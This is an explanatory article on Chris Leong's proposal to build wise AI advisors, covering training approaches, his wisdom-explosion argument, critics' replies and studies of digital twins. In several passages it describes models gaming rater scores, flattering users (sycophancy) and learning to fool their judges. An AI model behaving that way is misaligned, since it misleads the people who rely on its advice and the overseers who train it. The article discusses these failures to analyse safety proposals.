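# Chris Leong's proposal for wise AI advisors

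## What Leong means by a wise AI advisor

A wise AI advisor is an AI system that gives people advice meant to make their decisions wiser, but leaves them to decide and act for themselves. Chris Leong, who works in AI safety (the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm), has argued since October 2024 that researchers should build such systems. He worries that AI is becoming more powerful much faster than people are becoming wiser. Leong had earlier helped build the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand, according to *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, ERA Fellowship's list of participants in a Cambridge research programme.

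Suppose a woman's father can no longer manage alone, and she has to choose between moving him into her spare room and finding him a care home. She describes the situation to an AI system. A merely knowledgeable system would list nearby homes and compare their fees. A wise one might ask whether anyone has talked to her father yet, point out that her budget depends on a job she has just said she wants to leave, and suggest a month's trial before she sells his house. She would still make the decision and the arrangements herself.

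In *Chris_Leong’s Shortform*, his running page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Leong writes of advisors for weightier decisions, which would help rival powers negotiate or help people work out where to put their resources and oversight before a threat arrives. The passage comes from a 2025 working draft, and he warns that he may not end up endorsing all of it. Much of his other writing on the subject is bullet-point notes and forum comments, so it is best read as thinking in progress.

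### From a language model to an advisor

Most of the advisors Leong discusses would start from a base model, which is a language model that has learned only to predict text, usually from a vast sample of the internet. If the woman typed her question into one, it might produce an answer or three more questions in the style of an advice column, since either could plausibly come next. Developers turn a base model into one that reliably answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

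What a model learns to do depends on its training target. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce what particular people say or do. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on one experienced nurse's case notes and letters until it answers roughly as she would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions of the model's answers. Human raters score several answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind that scored well, usually using a second model trained to predict the scores.

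Scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. A model under strong pressure to score well may find ways to raise its score that have little to do with giving good advice. One familiar result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If the woman writes that she can't bear the thought of a care home, she has revealed which answer will please her. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong thinks questions about wisdom are especially likely to reveal the user's views in this way.

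He also expects Goodhart's law to be a bigger problem when the target is wisdom. People disagree about what is wise, and they can usually confirm it only by looking at many situations over a long time. Someone who rates the woman's answer this afternoon, for example, doesn't know how her father will be doing next spring. People also read assumptions into a situation without noticing.

Leong worries that the maker of a general chatbot has a commercial incentive to flatter users, because most of them know little about the subject they're asking about. He believes that a product for critically important decisions would create better incentives, even at the same company. He may be right, since buyers of such a product would lose more from bad advice. But powerful people also attract flatterers, and buyers who can't tell good advice from agreeable advice won't reward a company for giving good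 advice.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, so that capabilities grow faster and faster. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests that the leading AI companies may be making a grave mistake in aiming for one, and proposes a similar loop in which wisdom grows.

### The 2024 essay competition

Both sets of notes began as one entry in a competition that the research organisation AI Impacts ran with Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt (2024) announced it in April, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, with $25,000 in prizes. Its rationale was that people choose better when they understand more and have wise advice, and that because of AI they will face high-stakes decisions unlike any they have met. Cotton-Barratt argued that at some point the quality of those decisions will probably depend on how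 well machines can think about novel situations. He feared that smart action would be automated faster than wise action, and he invited entrants to ask, among other things, what proofs, audits or track record would let people trust an AI's advice correctly.

The organisers used "wisdom" to mean something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". In their view, a plan is smart but unwise when each step follows cleverly from the one before but the plan as a whole no longer serves its purpose. The woman might move to a cheaper home two hours away, then save more by selling her car. Her budget would be excellent, but she would have no way of visiting her father. The organisers also considered it wise to notice when an old way of describing a problem contains a bad assumption.

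The competition drew 90 entries. On 28 October 2024 the organisers announced four top prizes, and Leong won the third, worth $4,000, behind Rudolf Laine and Thane Ruthenis. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes the judges' comments, which generally concern the entries as first submitted. Leong originally submitted a single essay that argued for imitation learning. After hearing from the judges, he split it in two and softened that argument.

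Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge who works on long-term risks from AI, found the essay's overview of training methods more useful than its argument for imitation, which did not convince her. She thought Leong's analysis was reasonable but not outstanding, and she suspected that the bullet points hid gaps that full prose would have exposed. She still supported a top prize for solid and potentially useful work. Bradford Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, was more enthusiastic. He had nominated the entry, and he praised its sustained effort to weigh rival proposals and the obstacles to each. The prize is therefore decent evidence that Leong's overview is useful, but hardly evidence that any of the methods would work, which neither judge claimed.

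### A deliberately broad idea of wisdom

Leong's notion of wisdom is much wider than the organisers'. He treats it as a cluster of different things, which the wisdom-explosion notes illustrate with a coalition of AI safety groups that could plan wisely, coordinate wisely and persuade others without manipulating them. The 2025 draft adds the ability to find arrangements that leave all sides better off. Leong offers no unifying definition and instead asks readers to use their own and see whether his argument still holds.

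Leong deliberately avoids defining wisdom in detail at the outset. One reason is that readers who dislike the definition may never reach the argument. He also wants different people to pursue different kinds of wisdom, and fears that a detailed account of his own would anchor them to it. Finally, philosophers have disagreed about wisdom for millennia, and he doubts they will settle the matter before somebody builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He prefers to identify particular capabilities and rank them by their benefits, possible harms and feasibility.

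Leong uses the word "wisdom" rather than just discussing the separate capabilities because he thinks methods and obstacles will often carry over from one capability to the next, and a common name helps people see the connections. He wants humans to become wiser along with AI, particularly the people who build the systems. He also wants a different way of thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people would want. In his view, an advisor need not always act in line with human values, as long as it leads people to the right decision.

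This makes Leong's account imprecise, as he partly admits. He calls his definition of a wisdom explosion "rather vague" and apologises to readers whom it frustrates, but thinks it is good enough for opening up a subject. It may be, but the vagueness becomes a problem when anyone wants to run a test. If a new training method produced a system that planned better but was worse at admitting ignorance, readers would disagree about whether the experiment had succeeded, and Leong's account would give them no way to settle it.

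Another danger is that "wise" comes to mean little more than "good". Seth Herd, a LessWrong writer, raised this in an exchange in *All of Chris_Leong's Comments + Replies*. He thought Leong used the word to mean almost the same thing as "capabilities", with fewer made-up answers and more attention to context. Cotton-Barratt had anticipated a similar complaint about the competition. He granted that wisdom is a type of capability, but replied that in a system of a given general smartness, wisdom might keep up or lag behind. That seems right, but showing it would require measuring wisdom separately from smartness, which is hard when the notion of wisdom is broad.

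The choice of definition also affects how safe an advisor would be. Oscar Delaney's entry in the same competition, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, gives the examples of a firefighter who senses that a building is dangerous and a chess master who struggles to explain a move. If wisdom is like that, a wise AI will be hard to check. David Manley, another judge and later Leong's mentor, raised the same worry about Laine's essay. AI Impacts records that he questioned whether anybody should want systems whose insights people trust without seeing the reasoning behind them. Leong concedes that his own conception tends to have this problem. He thinks people should use reasoning they can inspect wherever possible, but doubts that it will be enough for the largest decisions about AI.

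### Why an advisor and not an agent

Leong's series of posts, *Wise AI Wednesdays*, covers AI and wisdom in general, but he says there that his special interest is in advisors "as opposed to agents that act directly in the world". An agent in this sense is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as booking the father's room, signing the contract and putting his house up for sale. The same underlying model could serve in either role, depending largely on what people connect it to. Leong says most writing on wise AI is about systems that act, including a 2024 paper by Samuel Johnson and colleagues that he otherwise admires.

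Leong gives three reasons for preferring wise advisors to wise autonomous agents. People add a layer of safety because they can make up for the AI's weaknesses. The benefits come sooner because people can use an advisor before anyone would be comfortable letting it act alone. And if advisors turn out not to be enough, they could help people decide whether and how to build wise autonomous agents.

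The safety layer is useful only if people can catch the advisor's mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to catch than others. If the advisor gets a care home's fees wrong, the woman can find out with one phone call. If its plan has drifted from its purpose, she has a fair chance of noticing because she knows why she started, but less of a chance if she approves the plan one step at a time. If it wrongly predicts that her father will settle in happily, she can't check that today. Her protection is the trial month, which lets her find out before she has done anything irreversible. The hardest mistakes to catch are the ones she shares with the advisor. If neither has thought of her brother, who would gladly take their father in, checking the advice won't reveal that option.

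People can also add mistakes. Leong imagines a rater who approves a piece of advice on one reading, and a user who then takes it in another reasonable sense and does something very foolish. He also notes that users may accept advice less critically from an AI trained to be wise than from imitations of several people who visibly disagree. A reputation for wisdom could therefore reduce the scrutiny that the safety argument depends on.

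These problems get worse as the stakes rise. Leong argues that unaided human wisdom falls far short of what the transition to advanced AI demands, since a single mistake could be ruinous and there is little time. Yet the same people who lack wisdom and time would have to catch the advisor's errors. This does not defeat the proposal, because recognising a good point is often easier than thinking of it, and an advisor that cannot act has at least one fewer way of doing harm. But Leong himself holds that wiser people are better at telling wise advice from unwise. If so, having humans check the advice gives the least protection to the people who most need the advisor.

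Leong suggests consulting a pool of advisors and taking dramatic action only if a large enough share of them agree, with testing beforehand. This should help against one-off errors, but it would help much less against errors shared by all the advisors, which are plausible if they come from the same base model or learned from the same raters.

The case for earlier benefits is stronger. A system that is usually sensible and occasionally absurd can be useful to someone who ignores the absurd parts of its advice, but few people would let it sell a house for them. Herd reported that Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, had already made him wiser by giving him a broader context for decisions. This is his own impression of himself, but Deep Research is an ordinary product that nobody had trained specifically for wisdom.

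Advice about whether to build autonomous agents is the hardest kind to check, because there is no precedent to compare it with and there may be no way to try it out for a month first. Leong does not claim to know where such advice would lead. He agrees that giving people advisors is the more promising approach at first, but says he has not decided how best to use the technology after that.

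## The 2024 argument for pursuing wisdom before more intelligence

Leong outlines his case for a wisdom explosion in bullet points. He argues that pursuing an intelligence explosion would most likely end in catastrophe, and that pursuing a wisdom explosion would be much safer. He supports most of the premises with only a sentence or two, because he planned to defend them properly in a later series of posts. In February 2025, he commented on Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* and described his own position as "the exact opposite". He said the full version of his argument would still take a while and linked to his notes.

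For simplicity, Leong divides the people who might build or obtain AI into two groups, one responsible and wise, the other irresponsible and unwise. He knows that responsibility and wisdom don't always go together. A careful company can still misjudge a situation, and an irresponsible criminal can be patient and shrewd.

### The case against an intelligence explosion

Leong starts from the claim that AI capabilities inevitably spread, because the open-source community is strong, researchers build careers by publishing, and companies struggle to keep spies out. He adds that attack has a large advantage over defence, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attempt. For example, if a country's defences stop 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is about 63%. As capabilities spread, more people can attempt attacks.

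Leong also assumes that leading developers have to race to keep their lead as rivals catch up. In his view, racing brings resources to reckless actors, while responsible ones need time to work out how to act wisely. He considers government procedures suited to technologies that develop more slowly, and he expects reckless actors to use their political influence to push society towards unwise policies.

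Few readers will dispute the premises about racing and slow government, because both are familiar. The claim that attack has the advantage over defence is much more doubtful, and Leong supports it with one sentence. A fix to widely used software protects every machine that installs it, and an attacker may have to get through several barriers in a row. Even a successful attack is a catastrophe only if the damage is enormous and nobody can undo it. Without the premise that attack has the advantage, Leong has described a fast and disorderly transition, which is worrying but doesn't make catastrophe the most likely result.

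### Why wisdom might be safer to pursue

The most important premise in the second half is that work on wisdom probably has fewer capability externalities, meaning that it does less to make AI more powerful in general. Leong thinks fairly weak base models might be enough for a wisdom explosion. He points out that the wisest people his readers know are not all exceptionally intelligent. But even an unexceptional person has a human brain and decades of experience, and a small language model may lack whatever those provide.

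He also thinks wisdom favours careful people over reckless ones. Reckless and malicious people are less likely to want it, especially if they have to give up more exciting capabilities to get it. Those who do want it would find a wisdom explosion hard to start, because it probably requires a minimum of wisdom from those involved. At best they would need more time or more capable AI to start one. And if they obtained a wise system, they might not know what to ask it. Leong concedes that a more capable system could suggest the right questions, but they might ignore its suggestions.

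Leong imagines that a reckless developer who acquires a wise system might realise his own foolishness, then delete the model, hand it to someone more responsible or try to become more responsible himself. Responsible people could also use such systems to persuade reckless ones honestly. Leong expects ordinary AI to become superhuman at persuasion soon, but thinks it is poorly suited to persuading without manipulation, which takes the same kind of difficult, subjective judgement as wisdom.

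All of this is conjecture, but the argument would still hold if no reckless developer ever reformed and honest persuasion never worked. It would fail if work on wisdom made AI much more powerful, because that would feed the race Leong wants to avoid, or if reckless people gained as much from wisdom as careful ones. The shrewd criminal is a problem here, since he would value an advisor that is good at strategy and coordination. In a footnote to his 2025 draft, Leong accepts that wise advisors could help malicious and reckless people act faster. He still expects a net benefit, because people can prepare many defences in advance.

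The hope of reform seems especially weak. Suppose the head of a reckless company asks a wise advisor about a product launch, and the advisor recommends waiting six months. He may just ask for the best way to launch on time. Leong himself thinks that wiser people are better at recognising wise advice, so this man would be among the least likely to see that the advisor is right.

### How wisdom could compound

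That same idea is Leong's main reason for thinking wisdom could build on itself. A wiser person is better at telling whose advice is wise and at seeing which assumptions to question, and both make it easier to become wiser.

Leong prefers a loop that runs through people and AIs together, in one organisation or several that collaborate, to the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single AI system improves itself. Suppose a research group trains an advisor, which points out that only engineers have been rating its answers. The group recruits a mediator and a retired judge, and their ratings help train a better advisor. The new advisor points out that the group never checks how its past decisions turned out. The group starts checking, and what it learns about its own judgement improves the next round.

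Leong finds the version with several organisations particularly compelling. Developing all the abilities he counts as wisdom would take a lot of work, and collaborators could pool their resources. They could also attempt what the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch calls a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions change the course of civilisation over many steps. Critch considers this easier, safer and more legitimate than one actor changing it with a single decisive act.

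*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea, a "virtuous cycle" in which improvements in an AI's robustness, ability to explain itself and ability to cooperate support one another. The paper traces all three to metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, for example by noticing the limits of one's knowledge. Leong pointed out the resemblance when he shared the paper. It is encouraging that others reached a similar idea, but even if the cycle is plausible, the improvements can still taper off.

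A simple calculation, which is not Leong's own, illustrates why. Suppose the first gain in wisdom is 1 unit and each gain produces *r* times as much further gain. If *r* is 0.5, the next gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The total approaches 2, so the loop only doubles the first gain. For any *r* below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*), which is 10 units when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

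Leong's reasoning makes it plausible that *r* is more than zero, since some wisdom helps people get more, but it gives no reason to think that *r* reaches 1. His argument may not require that, because he suspects that the wisdom needed to save the world, though superhuman, would not have to be "that superhuman". A loop with *r* at 0.8 would multiply the first gain by five, which might be enough. But "explosion" would then be the wrong word, and the size of the first gain would matter as much as the loop.

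Speed matters too. Even if *r* is 1, the loop will be slow if each round takes a year, and people often need at least that long to find out whether important advice was good. Putting people in the loop may well make it safer, but each round then has to wait for them.

Leong also suggests that people might not need much wisdom to start the process, as long as they aren't so ideological that they can't escape an attractor, a way of thinking that keeps pulling them back. This would make a wisdom explosion easier to achieve, but it would also lower the barrier that was supposed to keep reckless people out, since a greedy and careless developer with no ideology might be able to start one.

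### Whether wisdom could come first

Leong himself raises a serious objection, which is that wisdom is harder to train than intelligence. Developers can train intelligence on problems with known solutions, such as maths problems, or in a simulator that shows whether an action worked. They have no answer key for questions such as whether two rival governments should trust each other. He replies that developers can still use such problems and simulators to train wisdom, provided they are more careful. This reply is reasonable, but intelligence would still be much easier to train.

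Leong's hope of reaching wisdom first depends on wisdom not being "really about cognitive firepower". If it isn't, a wisdom explosion might start at a lower level of capability than an intelligence explosion, and therefore earlier. Smaller models may also be easier to control, which would help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to adopt the goals its developers meant to train into it. He calls this benefit "plausible, but unclear".

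Leong admits in a note that OpenAI's o1 model made the low-capability route less likely. Released in 2024, o1 reasoned at length before answering, and its performance suggested that developers could get better results by giving a model more computing time for each question. He doesn't elaborate, but the most likely reason is that if extra computing time makes a modest base model much more capable, an intelligence explosion doesn't require an enormous one.

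His hope looks even weaker if AI has already begun to improve itself, a possibility Leong raised in a later comment. The intelligence loop would then be running while the wisdom loop is still only a proposal.

Leong thinks a wisdom explosion is worth investigating even if it turns out to be impossible or incoherent, because the investigation would expose assumptions people didn't know they had. That is a good reason to discuss the idea, but not to reorganise AI research around it. Nobody commented when Leong linked to the notes on LessWrong on 31 October 2024.

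### The February 2025 draft

Leong made a different argument in "Why the focus on wise AI advisors?", a working draft he first posted in February 2025 and kept revising into the summer with Christopher Clay as editor. He calls it a kind of manifesto and says it sets out an optimistic case. The wisdom explosion is now only the best outcome, in which small improvements in advisors help people build better ones until the process sustains itself. In a footnote, he agrees that nobody is likely to convince all the major AI companies to pursue it.

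The draft mainly argues that unaided human wisdom is far from enough for the transition to advanced AI. AI can cause harm in so many ways that a weak defense against any one of them leaves society exposed. People disagree deeply about what will happen and what to do, and money and status distort the debate. There is also little time, particularly for international agreements, which usually take years.

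Leong distinguishes between hindsight, which people gain from bitter experience, and foresight, which lets them see what to do without it. A town gains hindsight, for example, when it learns from a few floods where not to build houses. The faster a technology develops, the less time people have to learn from experience, and some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them. He concludes that society will have to rely heavily on foresight, and he doesn't expect more capable AI to provide it by default.

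This argument is better than the one from 2024 because it doesn't require wisdom to compound. A single good advisor at the right moment would be enough to make a difference, but somebody has to build it in time, which Leong treats as uncertain.

Leong considers a few alternatives to wise AI advisors. He thinks a pause in AI development would face powerful opposition. Even if a pause were necessary, persuading enough countries and companies to agree to one, and to end it at the right time, would probably take a major increase in wisdom. In his view, dealing with threats one at a time won't work if too many arrive at once, and making people wiser without AI is worthwhile but slow. His own plan also depends on people already having some wisdom, since they need it to adopt wise advisors and listen to them.

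Leong is much less confident about capability externalities in the draft. He says that the benefits and side effects will vary hugely between wisdom-related capabilities, and that he hasn't yet had time to work out which are worth pursuing. Elsewhere in the draft, he still thinks that wisdom technology favours careful people overall.

### Herd's reply

Seth Herd commented on Leong's draft that work on wise advisors would be thoroughly useful as a supplement to work on the hard parts of alignment, but couldn't replace that work. He had explained why in the comments on *Imagining and building wise machines*, where he argued that metacognition helps an AI avoid mistakes by its own standards but doesn't correct bad goals. A system with a harmful goal could use better self-checking to pursue that goal more competently.

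Herd also expected wiser advisors to arrive with little or no special effort. He thought simple prompts, and later software that guides a model through a task in steps, could do much to turn knowledge into wisdom. He cited OpenAI's rival Perplexity, which had released a tool nearly as good as OpenAI's Deep Research within a week or two. This suggested to him that good prompts accounted for much of the benefit. AI companies would want such improvements anyway, because better advice has obvious economic value.

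Herd was scathing about Leong's claim that training a truly wise AI isn't obviously harder than other ambitious safety plans, such as understanding a neural network down to its individual weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He replied that nobody was likely to carry out any of those plans before artificial general intelligence arrived, and that plans nobody carries out are all equally worthless. This criticism is fair, because being no harder than several impractical plans is little reason to pursue a plan.

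Herd's most serious warning was about false wisdom. He feared that sycophantic AIs and overconfident people would reinforce one another's mistakes about alignment, and he ranked this among the most likely routes to disaster. For the same reason, he preferred AI that helps people think to AI that is wiser than people, which they would simply have to trust.

In his direct reply, Leong agreed about starting with advisors but did not address the other points. When a commenter asked why wise advisors would escape the general problems of AI, he answered that developers will train AI anyway, and that things will probably go badly if they train only capabilities. Leong does respond to Herd's prediction about AI companies in the draft, where he argues that they have a much stronger profit motive to pursue capabilities, and that a delay of a few months could leave people without a wise advisor for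 a crucial decision.

If Herd is right, safety researchers who work on wisdom will mostly speed up work that companies would have done anyway. Publishing a technique a year early would give people better advice a year sooner, but it might also give them more powerful AI a year sooner. Whether the researchers have helped depends on which effect is larger, and neither Leong nor Herd offers a way to measure that.

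### Leong's later doubts

Leong has since become more worried about this himself. In a one-sentence LessWrong comment, probably written between late July and September 2026, he said he was "worried most wisdom capabilities might be acceleratory", then asked whether this mattered, since AI might already be improving itself. The remark is too brief and tentative to read as a retraction, but it differs considerably from his 2024 premise that wisdom probably has fewer capability externalities.

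In another comment he lists two criticisms that "deeply worry" him: that this would have been a great plan for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that wisdom might be a key bottleneck for capabilities. If AI systems can already write code and run experiments but are poor at choosing which experiments to run, better judgement is what an AI company needs to go faster. Herd had similarly expected metacognition to be a major source of improvements in AI agents.

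Research on wisdom could speed up AI's self-improvement even if that process has already started. Leong is very sceptical of the argument that advancing AI now is fairly harmless because it uses up slack (an "overhang") that would otherwise cause a sudden jump later. In his view, each advance becomes the base for further ones. That would be equally true of an advance that came from research on wisdom.

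## Four ways to train a wise advisor, and why Leong preferred imitation

Leong compares four ways to train a wise advisor. Under imitation learning, the developer picks people it considers wise and trains a model to answer as each of them would. In the direct approach, people demonstrate and rate wise answers and the model learns to produce more like them, which is how companies usually build assistants. The principled approach starts from a theory of wisdom and builds a system that gives advice according to it. The scattergun approach uses a fixed stock of wise principles and anecdotes, and the model only learns from users' ratings which ones to show in which situation.

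With imitation, the woman who has to choose between her spare room and a care home for her father might consult models of a nurse, a family mediator and a man who once moved his own mother. She gets a question from the nurse model about how her father manages at night, and a suggestion from the mediator model to talk to her brother. The third model's output includes a warning that a trial month means an extra move for a confused old man, but the other two models' answers conflict with that warning.

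The direct approach gives her one fluent answer, which may be excellent or may recommend the spare room because raters preferred comforting answers. A principled system might apply a rule such as "when unsure, take a step you can undo" and recommend the trial month. If its developers never considered dementia, it could overlook the lasting harm a move can do. The scattergun system shows her "Ask the person whose life it is" and "Decide nothing permanent in a bad week", and leaves her to work out how they apply.

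Leong assesses the four approaches on several criteria, though he calls his ratings "essentially hot-takes". One criterion is adversarial optimisation, his term for when a model trained hard to seem wise learns to fool its judges. Another is generalisation, or how well a method works in situations unlike those in its training.

| | Imitation | Direct | Principled | Scattergun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
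| Power | Depends on who takes part | Very high | High in theory, much lower with a partial theory | Weak |
| Feasibility | Simple method, but accuracy and data may be hard | Very feasible | Completion unlikely | Very feasible |
| Risk of adversarial optimisation | Lower than for other targets | Serious | Much lower than direct, still worrying | Limited |
| Generalisation | Probably very good | Debatable | Perhaps the best if complete, otherwise large blind spots | Rather poor |
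| Coherence of the advice | Probably good | Quite poor | Best if complete | Poor |
| Potential for a wisdom explosion | Significant | Doubtful | Decent | Very limited |

Leong values coherence because a principle can be wise in one outlook and foolish in another. Warren Buffett might give good advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but someone who mixes their advice may achieve neither. The direct approach tends to mix outlooks because it merges the opinions of many raters. Imitation keeps each person's outlook intact, although Leong grants that even the wisest people may be very inconsistent.

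Leong is most pessimistic about completing a theory of wisdom. He suspects that even fifty years would be too short, because each school of research would discover huge blind spots in the one before. For the direct approach, he lists partial remedies, such as a second model that flags flattery and a detector that looks for signs of it inside the network. His best idea there is to "smash all of these different methods together and hope for the best".

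### The draft pipeline

Leong sketches how a developer might train the imitators, and admits that he doesn't know enough about training frontier models to say whether the plan is good. It has six steps:

1. Train a base model on text from the internet.
2. Fine-tune it on cleaner text, so that it stops producing occasional rubbish.
3. Fine-tune it on the kinds of writing it should produce, such as articles and chat logs. Low quality is acceptable at this stage.
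4. Fine-tune it on better examples, such as published philosophy essays and conversations in which people seriously try to answer the question.
5. Fine-tune it on material from everyone the developers have identified as wise.
6. Make a separate version for each of these people. This can be a full fine-tune or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a shared model.

Each training step uses less text than the one before, but of higher quality. This order makes sense because hardly anyone writes enough to teach a model both a language and a way of thinking, so the model has to learn general skills from other text first.

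Leong recognizes that a later step could undo an earlier one. If the nurse's data includes an evening of jokes with friends, step 6 could make the model less serious than it was after step 4. He suggests labelling each text at the start, for example as a serious discussion, and using the same label when someone asks the finished model for advice. He would prefer to avoid reinforcement learning altogether but isn't sure that is possible.

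### Why copying people might be safer

Leong's main argument for imitation is that being wrong about whether "X would say Y" is less harmful than being wrong about whether "Y is true". A model rewarded for answers that its judges consider wise might learn to fool them, and people would then act on bad advice. If the judges only ask whether the nurse being imitated would have given the answer, a model that fools them leaves people with a false idea of the nurse's opinion.

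The claim about the nurse is also easier to check. Developers can show her the answer and ask whether she would say it, whereas finding out that an answer was unwise can take long and painful experience. If the person being imitated is dead, developers can withhold some of that person's writings during training and test whether the model predicts them. The training data is also more reliable, because what somebody said is on record, while for most complicated decisions nobody knows what would have been best.

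The point about checking is strong, but the point about harm is weaker because it depends on what people do with the answer. If the woman consults the nurse's model because she trusts the nurse, she will probably act on its answer. If the model is wrong about the nurse's opinion, she is then likely to make a mistake about her father's care.

Leong mentions other ways imitation could fail. A model might still pick up goals its developers didn't intend. A faithful copy of someone who opposes the model's users might work against them. And people paid for their data might give the answers the developer wants, though Leong considers this better than RLHF because the developer is at least paying them to be themselves.

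A bigger difficulty is that an accurate copy of the nurse is only as good as the nurse, who can confirm every word and still be wrong. With imitation, we have to judge whether she is wise rather than whether each answer is. That is some progress, because a person, unlike a new answer, has a track record. Leong adds that choosing a person to copy also means choosing her way of reasoning about unfamiliar situations and her sense of when a situation is unfamiliar. But thirty good years on a hospital ward are weak evidence of how someone would reason about a treaty on AI.

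Leong also wants advisors to become wiser than the people they copy. He suggests giving a copy information that the original lacked, having copies debate one another, or training new models on what a group of copies concludes and then repeating the process. He is most hopeful about swarms of advisors that organise themselves. But his best argument fails here, because the further a system gets beyond the people it copies, the less they can vouch for it. The nurse can recognise one answer as hers, but nobody can confirm what she and forty other people would conclude after a year of discussion that never took place.

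### Whom to copy, and from what

Choosing whom to copy is subjective. Leong replies that the direct approach is just as subjective, since somebody has to pick the raters, and that naming people makes the choice visible, which he thinks is healthy for such big decisions. Different groups could choose different people, and the first advisors could help their developers notice whom they have left out. He also expects a few poor choices to do little damage if people use debate well.

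The reply about visibility is convincing, because it is easier to object to a list of twelve names than to an average of a thousand anonymous ratings. The reply about debate is less convincing, because somebody or something has to decide which copy won, and an audience that can't recognise wisdom may choose the most eloquent copy. Leong accepts in a note that a model that decides which copies to prioritise could learn to fool people about as much as one that selects wise sayings could.

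Data may also be scarce. Famous dead thinkers left plenty of writing, but they can't produce any more. Leong suggests training a separate model for each main interpretation of such a thinker, and asking scholars what the thinker might have said about modern questions. He sees great advantages in living volunteers. Developers can ask them about the decisions that matter, have them reconsider apparent contradictions, and get them to write out reasoning they would normally skip as too basic. Developers can also find questions on which the model is unsure and ask the volunteers about those.

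*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that works much like this last suggestion, for people who answer surveys. A model of each person answered a question when its confidence exceeded 75% and otherwise passed it to the person. The models answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The routine is clearly practical, but a busy judge or diplomat may not have time for it if a model returns about half of the questions, as these did.

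Copies of obscure people are also harder to check, because few others know them well enough. *mimeo* (2026), a project that turns experts' public work into instructions for AI agents, had this problem with its graders. To mark an answer wrong, a grader has to decide that it contradicts the expert, and a grader who has never heard of her can't do that with only a short answer key. Leong's check works best when the person herself will do the grading.

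### Intuition and open reasoning

Oscar Delaney, who won one of the $500 runner-up prizes AI Impacts announced, objects to the goal that all four methods share. In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, he defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. He compares it to a network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The network quickly proposes promising moves, and a search then works through how the game might continue. The network can rank moves but can't explain its ranking.

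He would rather have early advanced AI resemble the search. He contrasts a "Peter Singer AI", which carefully works out what follows from moral intuitions most people share, with a "Dalai Lama AI", which is full of insights nobody can verify. He thinks people should build the first and continue to rely on their own intuitions. Once they are very confident that they can trust their AI systems, they might let a wise one decide without explaining itself.

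Leong agrees with Delaney that people often can't explain their wise judgements. But Delaney would leave such judgements to humans, while Leong wants an advisor to help with them. Imitation gives Leong a partial reply to Delaney, because developers can compare an advisor's unexplained answer with the imitated person's own answer. This would show whether the advisor copies the person accurately, but not whether the person's intuition is sound.

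Delaney's alternative has its own difficulty, since it requires AI that always reports its reasoning truthfully. He points out that people often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards, and guesses that a version of AlphaGo with a language model attached would do much the same. If so, reasoning that looks transparent may be no easier to check than an intuition.

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines*, rejects the premise that Leong and Delaney share. He told Leong in correspondence that most definitions of wisdom in philosophy and behavioural science don't centre on intuition. He also said he has evidence from a wide range of countries that most cultures associate wise decisions mainly with deliberation. If he is right, an advisor could put much of its wisdom into words, and Delaney's objection would apply to less of it. But his cross-cultural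 evidence is about what people call wise, so it doesn't settle how wise people reach their decisions.

### Experiments on copying individuals

The closest experiments test only parts of Leong's proposal. None used AI to imitate a group of people chosen for their wisdom and then measured whether the AI's advice helped others make better decisions.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an early attempt to copy a thinker. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked 25 experts on his work to pick his answer to each from a set of five. The experts were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Even this old model could often pass for Dennett, but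 it also gave answers he would never have given. Dennett died in 2024, so anyone copying him now could check the copy only against his writings.

A model may also pick up a person's manner without his opinions, which matter more in a wise advisor. In *REALTALK* (2025), a study of 21 days of real conversations, fine-tuning a model on one speaker's messages taught it the speaker's style but barely changed how closely its messages matched the speaker's in content.

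Most recent work concerns "digital twins", models that predict how a particular person would answer questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting how one person would differ from another.

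The twins answered more like the generic model than like the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, reports a similar tendency towards typical answers. Both results support the worry that advisors built on one base model will share its errors. In Leong's debates, users might mistake the base model's opinion for a consensus of wise advisors.

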